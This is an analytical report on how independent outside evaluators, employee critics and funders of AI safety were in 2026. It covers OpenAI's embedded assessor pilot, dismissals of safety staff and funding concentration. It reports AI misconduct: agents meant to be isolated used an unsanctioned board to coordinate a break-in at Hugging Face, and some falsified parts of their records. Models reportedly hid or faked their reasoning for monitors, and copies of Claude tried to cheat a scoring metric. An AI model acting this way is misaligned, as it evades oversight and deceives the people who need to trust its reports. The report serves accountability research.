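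| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; publishes findings as it goes |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work. This is hard to dispute, since the main readers of that work are OpenAI's staff. The work may still make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent evaluation until Goodfire publishes something OpenAI didn't want published.

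OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

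Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will see the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's non-public tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each member of the team. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

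One term comes close to a veto. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. Apollo's argument implies that outsiders most need to examine these models. The main model in the break-in at Hugging Face in July was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

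Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. The pilot still provides more access than OpenAI gave outsiders a year earlier, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. Neither company's arrangement covers Google DeepMind.

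### What outsiders could establish about the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the break-in shows how such terms work when something has gone wrong. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

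The investigators could check some of OpenAI's data themselves. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. This showed that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. They could also check the date the attack stopped against the account from Hugging Face, which had its own reasons to get the facts right.

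The investigators reached that coverage only because OpenAI kept helping. The original plan gave them two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, and they substantially expanded and revised their report. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had to publish from roughly a fifth of the material.

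OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, which excluded earlier misconduct during training and the later compromise of its own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The questions did not cover whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or how good OpenAI's planned fixes were. Several of the omitted questions were on a list METR had published the day before the agreement. The Decoder summarises that list and reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

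The investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from the model too. To get through the transcripts in time, the investigators relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself behind about 5% of the agents. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

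OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators stated that the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR had a much worse outcome at Anthropic in November under broadly similar terms, so readers can't tell from the written terms alone how much they will get to see.

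In a footnote, the investigators say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and agreeing on redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. But evaluators who need a company's invitation to investigate again have to consider how it will react to their report, however honest they are and whoever funds their work.

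The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it does not show whether OpenAI had handled the risk responsibly, because OpenAI never agreed to let anyone investigate that.

### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and announced in September that he would join METR. Josh Engels, who had worked on interpretability, moved to METR from Google DeepMind the same month.

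Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He would like AI progress to go no faster than it does now. But he doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible, which would give the companies a reason to deal with the risks. He also thinks no organisation can do this alone.

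People like Benton are useful to METR because they know where to look. Barnes explains that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs people who follow frontier research closely, and it has to compete with the companies to hire them. But a former employee may have to judge the work of friends, or may still own shares in the company. Benton's former manager still worked at Anthropic when Benton wrote his announcement. A sensible rule would keep new recruits away from assessments of their previous employer for a year or so, but METR has only a few dozen staff and might find that difficult.

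The UK institute has recruited from the companies too, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

Moves from evaluators to AI companies are more worrying for independence than moves the other way. The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly. She left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. Nothing suggests that she was lenient in the hope of a job, but outsiders can't check, and her former colleagues can see that such jobs exist. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo, went to Goodfire, which isn't a frontier company but now works inside one.

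A company can also try to buy an evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned the offer down. If Goodfire had accepted, one of the four outside assessors would have become an internal team.

These cases are too few to show which way most people move. Evaluators could answer this by publishing a yearly list of where their new hires came from and where their departing staff went. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which suggests the company takes the problem seriously.

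### Whether there are enough evaluators

METR (31), Apollo (19) and the UK institute (50) had 100 technical FTEs in total in McAleese's 2025 count. That was about 17% of the technical field, and more than he attributed to the three main companies combined. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists another 25 governance staff at the UK institute and 15 people at Transluce. But many of these people do general research, build software or write about policy, so the number examining a particular company at any one time is much smaller.

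If the three organisations grew at 21% a year, the same rate as the technical field, they would have had about 120 technical staff by late 2026. METR has probably grown faster, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If each employee costs $500,000 a year (a guess, but METR has to compete with company salaries), that would pay for 47 people for three years, though some of the money will go on computing. A total of 120 to 150 for the three organisations seems a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026.

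By early November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released at least six major models that year: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. METR lists pre-release evaluations for only two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Scheming research* page, so a second evaluator doesn't necessarily double the number of models tested.

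Counting releases is a little unfair to METR, which considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than testing each model at release. Over the same period it published about ten assessments of particular companies. Six or seven were about Anthropic alone, three were about OpenAI alone, one covered four companies, and none was about Google DeepMind alone. Companies that cooperate more seem to receive more scrutiny, so a lack of bad news about a company may only mean that it has given fewer outsiders access.

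Incidents put more strain on evaluators than releases do. In October, Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reported that incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions had occurred every week or two since late August. This is a news site's rough figure for a bad couple of months, but if that rate held, there would be 26 to 52 incidents a year. The Hugging Face investigation took three people about four weeks from agreement to publication, or at most 12 person-weeks. Investigating every incident the same way would take 7 to 14 people working full-time, assuming 46 working weeks a year. METR could just about manage that if it dropped much of its other work.

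An investigation that also looked for causes in training and checked the company's fixes would need far more people. If five investigators spent twelve weeks on each incident, 26 to 52 incidents a year would require 34 to 68 people, more than METR's entire technical staff in 2025. Most incidents are presumably too minor for such an investigation. If one in five warranted it, the work would again need about 7 to 14 people, so the existing evaluators could cover the worst cases but would have few spare staff in a year with many serious incidents.

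More staff would help outside evaluators only where companies give them access. The three investigators at OpenAI started with a two-day visit because OpenAI had offered one, and thirty investigators would have faced the same seven questions.

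## Finding out who is still free to criticise the companies

METR's investigators at OpenAI could pursue only the questions the company had agreed to. Employees who talk to reporters, or who resign and explain why in public, need no such agreement. Much of what the public learned about the companies' safety problems in autumn 2026 came from such employees. They know more than any outside critic but have more to lose, and nobody has measured how many of their colleagues keep quiet. Outside critics depend on the companies less directly, partly through donors, and that dependence will probably grow.

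### What critics know and what speaking could cost them

| Group | What it knows | What it risks by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Unreleased models, internal arguments, results the company never published | Their jobs, shares they don't yet own outright, legal action over confidential information |
| Former staff | The same things, up to the day they left | Legal action, future jobs in the industry and, under some contracts, their shares |
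| Nonprofits | Released models, and whatever a company agrees to show them | Access and donations |
| Academics | Released models and published papers | Access, company grants and their students' job prospects, but seldom their own jobs if they have tenure |
| Journalists | What their sources tell them | The trust of those sources |

For current staff, shares can matter more than salary. Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees in August 2026 and was aiming for a stock market listing at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At that valuation, a hundred-thousandth of the company would be worth $20 million. Anthropic apparently recognises this danger, since it reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

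The risk is much smaller for famous researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite scientists who openly clash with their employers over strategy. The companies can't easily replace them, and largely let them say what they like on social media. A programme manager or a recent graduate has much less protection, so the people who speak publicly are not a fair sample of those who have doubts.

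Former staff can speak more freely, and people may also take them more seriously. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, said the company had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that he also thought people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from industry. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly when the companies release a new model every few months.

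### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to disparage it, under threat of losing all their equity. The terms also forbade them to discuss the promise. Commenters under *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* praised one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, for helping to expose this. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not enforce the terms.

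The secrecy did as much harm as the promise not to criticise, because it made silence misleading. Suppose 20 people leave a company that handles risks badly, and each, if free to speak, has an independent 20% chance of saying so in public. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If nobody criticises a well-run company, an observer who doesn't know about the promises could take complete silence as strong evidence of good conduct.

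If the terms cut each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance of complete silence is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and the observer should still put the chance of bad conduct at 40%. Someone who doesn't know about the terms would draw the first conclusion.

Kokotajlo also complained to Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, which is consistent with what Transformer heard about publication review at OpenAI.

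OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. The main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier, which the company considered a leak. He says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about security. *The Right to Warn* found no denial of this, but it remains only his account.

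### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites the Journal's report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

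OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the three researchers but said little about what they had done. It accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and the trust that its work requires, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a week later the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

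The researchers' accounts differ. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but wouldn't put this in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was working with other companies to keep advanced models monitorable. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

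On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR and leaking concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model to the press. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also thought the abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in.

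Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has secrets that competitors and criminals want, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to reveal them. But even if all three dismissals were justified, OpenAI never said which acts broke the rules, so its remaining staff have to guess what they may tell an evaluator, and cautious people will assume they may say less than the rules allow.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI didn't end the work, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. METR might struggle to tell whether OpenAI's staff now answer its questions less frankly.

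### Whether jobs, friends and donors keep outsiders quiet

People who have never worked for a frontier company may also hold back criticism. A trainee who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to avoid criticising it, and safety fellowships now train far more people than the field can hire. Nobody seems to have tested whether trainees who apply to the companies criticise them less than those who don't.

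Friendship could also discourage criticism. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a single effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Such ties make it awkward to attack a company in public, although they also let outsiders hear when something is wrong there.

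Money leaves better records. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. (Transformer's earlier figure of $205 million since January 2024 is much lower, and presumably covers less of its giving.)

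Calculating its share requires figures for the other funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 funders, though many of its numbers are guesses and it sometimes counts the same money twice. The percentages here are shares of the listed totals, about $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (72%) | $1 billion (56%) | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
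| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $350 million (20%) | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million (14%) | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million (5%) | $100 million (6%) | Not given |
| Seven smaller funders | $64 million (12%) | $80 million (4%) | Various, including the investor Jaan Tallinn |

Using Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 lowers its share from 72% to 70%. The effective number of funders, calculated in the same way as for employers, was about 1.8 in 2025 and would be 2.6 in 2026, compared with about 31 effective employers in the technical field based on McAleese's count. Philanthropic money is therefore far more concentrated than jobs, although the list leaves out governments and the companies' spending on their own research.

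Even these shares may understate Coefficient Giving's influence. Its staff write in a passage of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it also advises dozens of other safety funders, some with billions to give. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares its position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it provides a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and hopes other donors will correct its blind spots. It adds that many of its top grantees want to get less than half of their income from any one source. Some can manage this, but the field as a whole can't while one funder supplies 72% of its philanthropic income.

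A grantee whose income swings widely, such as Redwood Research, has to care what its main funder thinks. Redwood's revenue almost disappeared in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and it kept going by spending its savings. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

Depending on Coefficient Giving is still different from depending on a frontier company. Most of its money comes from Facebook wealth. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Coefficient Giving cites this approvingly. It also thinks many frontier company employees could do more good by leaving to start their own projects, and offers to fund them. Karnofsky's marriage and job give it a reason to have clear conflict-of-interest rules, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that they had affected its grants.

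The new funding comes from sources with closer ties to the companies. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give a seventh of the listed total in 2026, although part of its money will go to biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Anthropic's founders could eventually give much more. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven had pledged 80% of their wealth, which Forbes put at about $3.7 billion each. Together, the pledges come to about $21 billion. Forbes's estimate seems to assume that the company is worth $183 billion. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was aiming for in August, the same stakes would be worth nearly 11 times as much, before dilution from new shares.

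Anthropic's staff also have reasons to donate. The company has offered to match employees' donated shares, at first three for one on up to half of an employee's equity grant, and later one for one on up to a quarter.

The founders' pledges cover every cause and aren't legally binding, so nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. But if the founders gave safety groups 1% of the lower figure each year, that would be about $207 million, more than the combined total of about $154 million that the ten funders other than Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

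Donors can influence a field through what they choose to fund, without threatening or censoring anyone. Someone who became rich at Anthropic probably thinks the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier, and may sincerely prefer to fund interpretability or testing over a campaign to shut Anthropic down. If enough donors think this way, campaign groups will stay small while other safety groups grow. A fair test would compare how fast the two kinds of group grow as the money arrives, which requires recording their budgets now.

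There is some evidence that groups can criticise a company their donor has invested in. SaferAI rates AI companies on their safety practices, and its main funder is Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR avoids this conflict of interest by refusing donations from frontier company employees. Most nonprofits would find that harder because they lack METR's reputation with other donors.

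### How much self-censorship there is

Evidence of self-censorship has to show that someone held back a criticism for fear of the consequences. Silence isn't enough, because a person who says nothing may agree with the company. An admission would be enough, as would a clear difference between what the same people say anonymously and under their own names. A change in what people say soon after they leave, or after their shares become theirs to keep, would also be informative. Researchers could also check whether former OpenAI staff became more critical after the company's non-disparagement terms ended, compared with people who had left other companies.

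METR's investigators wrote that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls, which is unusually direct evidence from outsiders. Among insiders, Brundage and Kokotajlo complained about limits on publishing, and the three dismissed researchers believed that colleagues had become afraid. This last claim is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company.

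Anonymous interviews hint at how private opinion differs from public opinion. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some said things that few employees say in public, for instance that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. But people also ask for anonymity because they have promised to keep company information confidential, so the interviews don't show how many would speak if they had nothing to fear.

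This evidence shows that self-censorship happens, but not whether a tenth of researchers hold back or most do. An anonymous survey could measure how common it is by asking people at companies, nonprofits and universities whether they had left out a criticism of a frontier company in the past year, and why.

### Critics the companies produced themselves

Some of the harshest criticism of 2026 came from people the companies had hired. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Employees had to stay for six months before they owned any shares, and he left after four. Leaving early cost him a good deal of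 money and made it harder to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's valuation.

Coxon wasn't a safety researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining, in which a model absorbs vast quantities of data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). His resignation is therefore poor evidence that hiring safety researchers produces critics.

The response from Coxon's colleagues is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade, though he considered the risk from current models low. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making sure that a system smarter than people would obey them. Several other current employees endorsed Coxon's concerns. An outside academic could have said the same, but would have found it much harder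 to show that the company had no plan.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, according to Digital Market Reports. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job was to tell the public how safe OpenAI's models were, so his complaint is more directly relevant to safety work than Coxon's.

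Staff who stay can also change what a company does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says that its policy depends mainly on what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies point out that executives were also responding to a political backlash. The employees may be slightly overstating their role, but they clearly had some influence.

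Concentration probably makes it easier for safety researchers to criticise the companies. Researchers who work in the same building can find out who agrees with them, and a company that can't replace them quickly has to listen. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition about the pace of frontier development. Unlike the same number of people spread over a hundred nonprofits, they could have threatened to stop building frontier models.

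By November the disagreement extended to the companies' main business, training and releasing models. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Others thought the problems were fixable. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

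### Whether inside criticism can replace outside criticism

Inside critics are well informed and have some influence over decisions, but outsiders can't check most of what they say. Readers of Mills's report can't find out which models hid their reasoning, how often, or in what tests. METR's report on the break-in covers a much narrower subject, but it gives numbers and explains where they came from, so sceptics can examine them.

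Criticism from inside also leaves some subjects out. The dissenters of autumn 2026 mostly worried about losing control of very powerful AI and about the speed of development, the same risks that brought many of them to the companies. Strauss and colleagues, who care more about medical errors or the effects of advertising in products people already use, would find few allies among them. People who doubt that frontier companies should exist are also unlikely to apply for jobs there.

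Insiders' freedom to speak also depends on how hard they are to replace. It could shrink if the companies found more researchers, or if AI systems took over more of the research. Tenured academics and well-funded nonprofits don't have this problem, though nonprofits do have to consider their donors.

Outside critics, however, would often not know what to investigate without help from people inside the companies. If every safety-minded employee followed Bengio's appeal to leave, the field would gain many well-informed critics, but their knowledge of the companies would become more outdated with each new model. METR would also have fewer people to ask. Its investigators needed someone at OpenAI to answer their technical questions, and that person no longer worked there little more than a month after they published their report.

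## Estimating what one company's decision could do to the field

OpenAI dismissed only three safety researchers in October 2026. Closing a whole team would affect far more people, but the damage to the field would depend on how many stopped doing safety research. In the cases so far, many carried on, often at another AI company and sometimes within weeks. Work that needs a company's own models and computing power is harder to move. The nonprofits' largest funder could probably do more damage by stopping its grants than OpenAI could by closing all its safety teams.

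### A stress test in four steps

Bank regulators ask what a recession would do to a bank's balance sheet. A similar test works for a research field:

1. Name the shock, including who decides and how suddenly it takes effect.
2. Count the researchers it would interrupt, as a share of the field.
3. Ask what work stops, and whether anyone else is doing it.
4. Estimate how soon the people return to safety research and how soon the work itself resumes. These may happen at different times and places.

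Five kinds of shock seem worth testing.

| Shock | Who feels it first | What could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A company closes a safety team | The team's members | Other employers hire them, or they continue in another team |
| It withdraws computing power | Staff who run large experiments | Smaller models that answer the same question |
| It drops a research agenda | Specialists, and outsiders who followed the company's lead | Groups that never depended on the company |
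| It ends outside access | Evaluators and anyone who studies its closed models | Rivals' models and openly released ones |
| A government or a market damages it | Possibly everyone who works there | Courts, savings and other customers |

Dropping an agenda isn't always a loss. Google DeepMind's partial retreat from interpretability probably moved people from a weaker method to better ones.

OpenAI's safety staff are a good example for the second step because estimates of their number differ widely. McAleese counted 15 of them in a technical field of 604, so losing them all would remove about 2.5% of the field. If OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, as Mentat reported, the loss would be 200 of 892, or about 22%. Applying the same broad definition of safety work to everyone would make the loss 200 of 1,361, or about 15%.

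These percentages treat everyone as gone for good. A better measure is the number of researcher-years the field loses over some period:

L = N × (qT + (1 − q)d)

Here N is the number of people affected, q is the share who leave safety research permanently, T is the length of the period in years, and d is the time the others need to get going again. Suppose a quarter leave permanently and the rest need six months. Over two years, 100 people would normally do 200 researcher-years of work, and they now lose

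100 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 87.5

or about 44% of it. Under these assumptions, losing OpenAI's safety teams would cost the whole technical field about 1% of its work over two years on the low count and about 10% on the high one.

The loss depends a good deal on the length of the delay. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, mentions reports that Google DeepMind holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, on full pay. If the delay were a year instead of six months, the 100 people would lose 125 researcher-years, or 63%. A company that had closed the team itself would have less reason to enforce such a clause, though it might still want to keep its methods from a rival.

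A test that blamed every departure on the closure of a team would overstate the closure's effect, because some people would have left anyway. Nolan cites data from the investment firm SignalFire showing that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years. That figure covers all staff, and safety researchers may behave differently.

Headcounts can also obscure how much a particular topic depends on one company. In Delaney and colleagues' count, Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the companies' papers on mechanistic interpretability, so if it had dropped the topic, most of the companies' work on it would have disappeared. The topic would have survived because many researchers elsewhere study it, but a topic that requires access to unreleased models might not survive a similar decision.

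A company could interrupt more research by ending outside access to its models than by closing a team. Suppose half of the 519 technical researchers outside the three main companies use one company's closed models, and losing these models slows each of them by a quarter. The field would then lose the equivalent of about 65 people, more than McAleese lists for all of Anthropic. These proportions are invented, and the loss would be smaller if researchers could switch to a rival's model. It would be larger if they relied on AI agents to run their experiments, because they would lose some of those agents as well as the models they study.

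### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people who said the team never got close to that share. The team had to rely on its allocation in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. It did publish a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation in December 2023, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

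Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source thought it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year without breaking its promise.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said the shortage had been there from the start. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. So the damage had begun at least six months before OpenAI closed the team. It would not have shown up in a headcount, because the researchers still had their jobs.

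OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had chosen to integrate the work across its research. If the technical field grew 21% a year, as in McAleese's model, it had about 500 people in 2024, and these 25 were about 5% of them.

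Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed continued similar projects on other teams. But he also estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up". The roughly 14 people who left were about 3% of the technical field. Not all of them had worked on Superalignment, and he said the decline began before the team closed, so the closure caused only part of the loss.

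Leike was out of work for less than two weeks, according to Quartz, before he joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that his new team would study scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to do alignment research.

All three lines were still active at Anthropic two years later, and its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that combined them. Nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting earlier methods. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers disqualified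 the copies' attempts to cheat, such as ignoring the teacher and telling the strong model to choose the most common answer.

A team outside the frontier companies could have done most of this work. The strong and weak models were small ones that anyone can download, and a university group could have paid for the experiment. But the researchers also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. Only people with access to that system could have run this test. If Anthropic closed its team, other researchers could soon resume the small experiments, but not the test on Claude.

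Under the stress test, the loss of Superalignment looks fairly mild. The team's best-known research survived, and its co-leader was soon working again. The main loss may be research the team never had enough chips to attempt, which is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to identify.

### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

Closing a team can also cost the field very little. Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. (Counts of six probably leave out Achiam, who became the company's chief futurist.)

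OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. It described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission, and said the work would continue across the company. If that description is accurate, hardly any technical research stopped. Even if all seven had left the field, the loss would have been about 0.6% of the 1,093 people in McAleese's two tables.

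But people who are reassigned may still leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam had left OpenAI by August, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there. A stress test should follow the members of a closed team for at least a year, because one that stopped in February would have recorded no departures.

Another reported closure at OpenAI is harder to assess. The Preparedness team judged whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff on other teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological risks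 and cyberattacks.

OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders of this work all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts roughly agree on who does what and differ mainly on whether the arrangement still counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the estimated loss of researchers is zero.

The field could still lose something if no single group at OpenAI can compare all the risks and argue against a release. But as The Next Web points out, a company can easily ignore a central team's warnings, and specialists who work beside the engineers may understand the models better. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August after finding that its cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Evidently somebody there could still call for restraint, although OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision.

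### Whether leavers simply join another company

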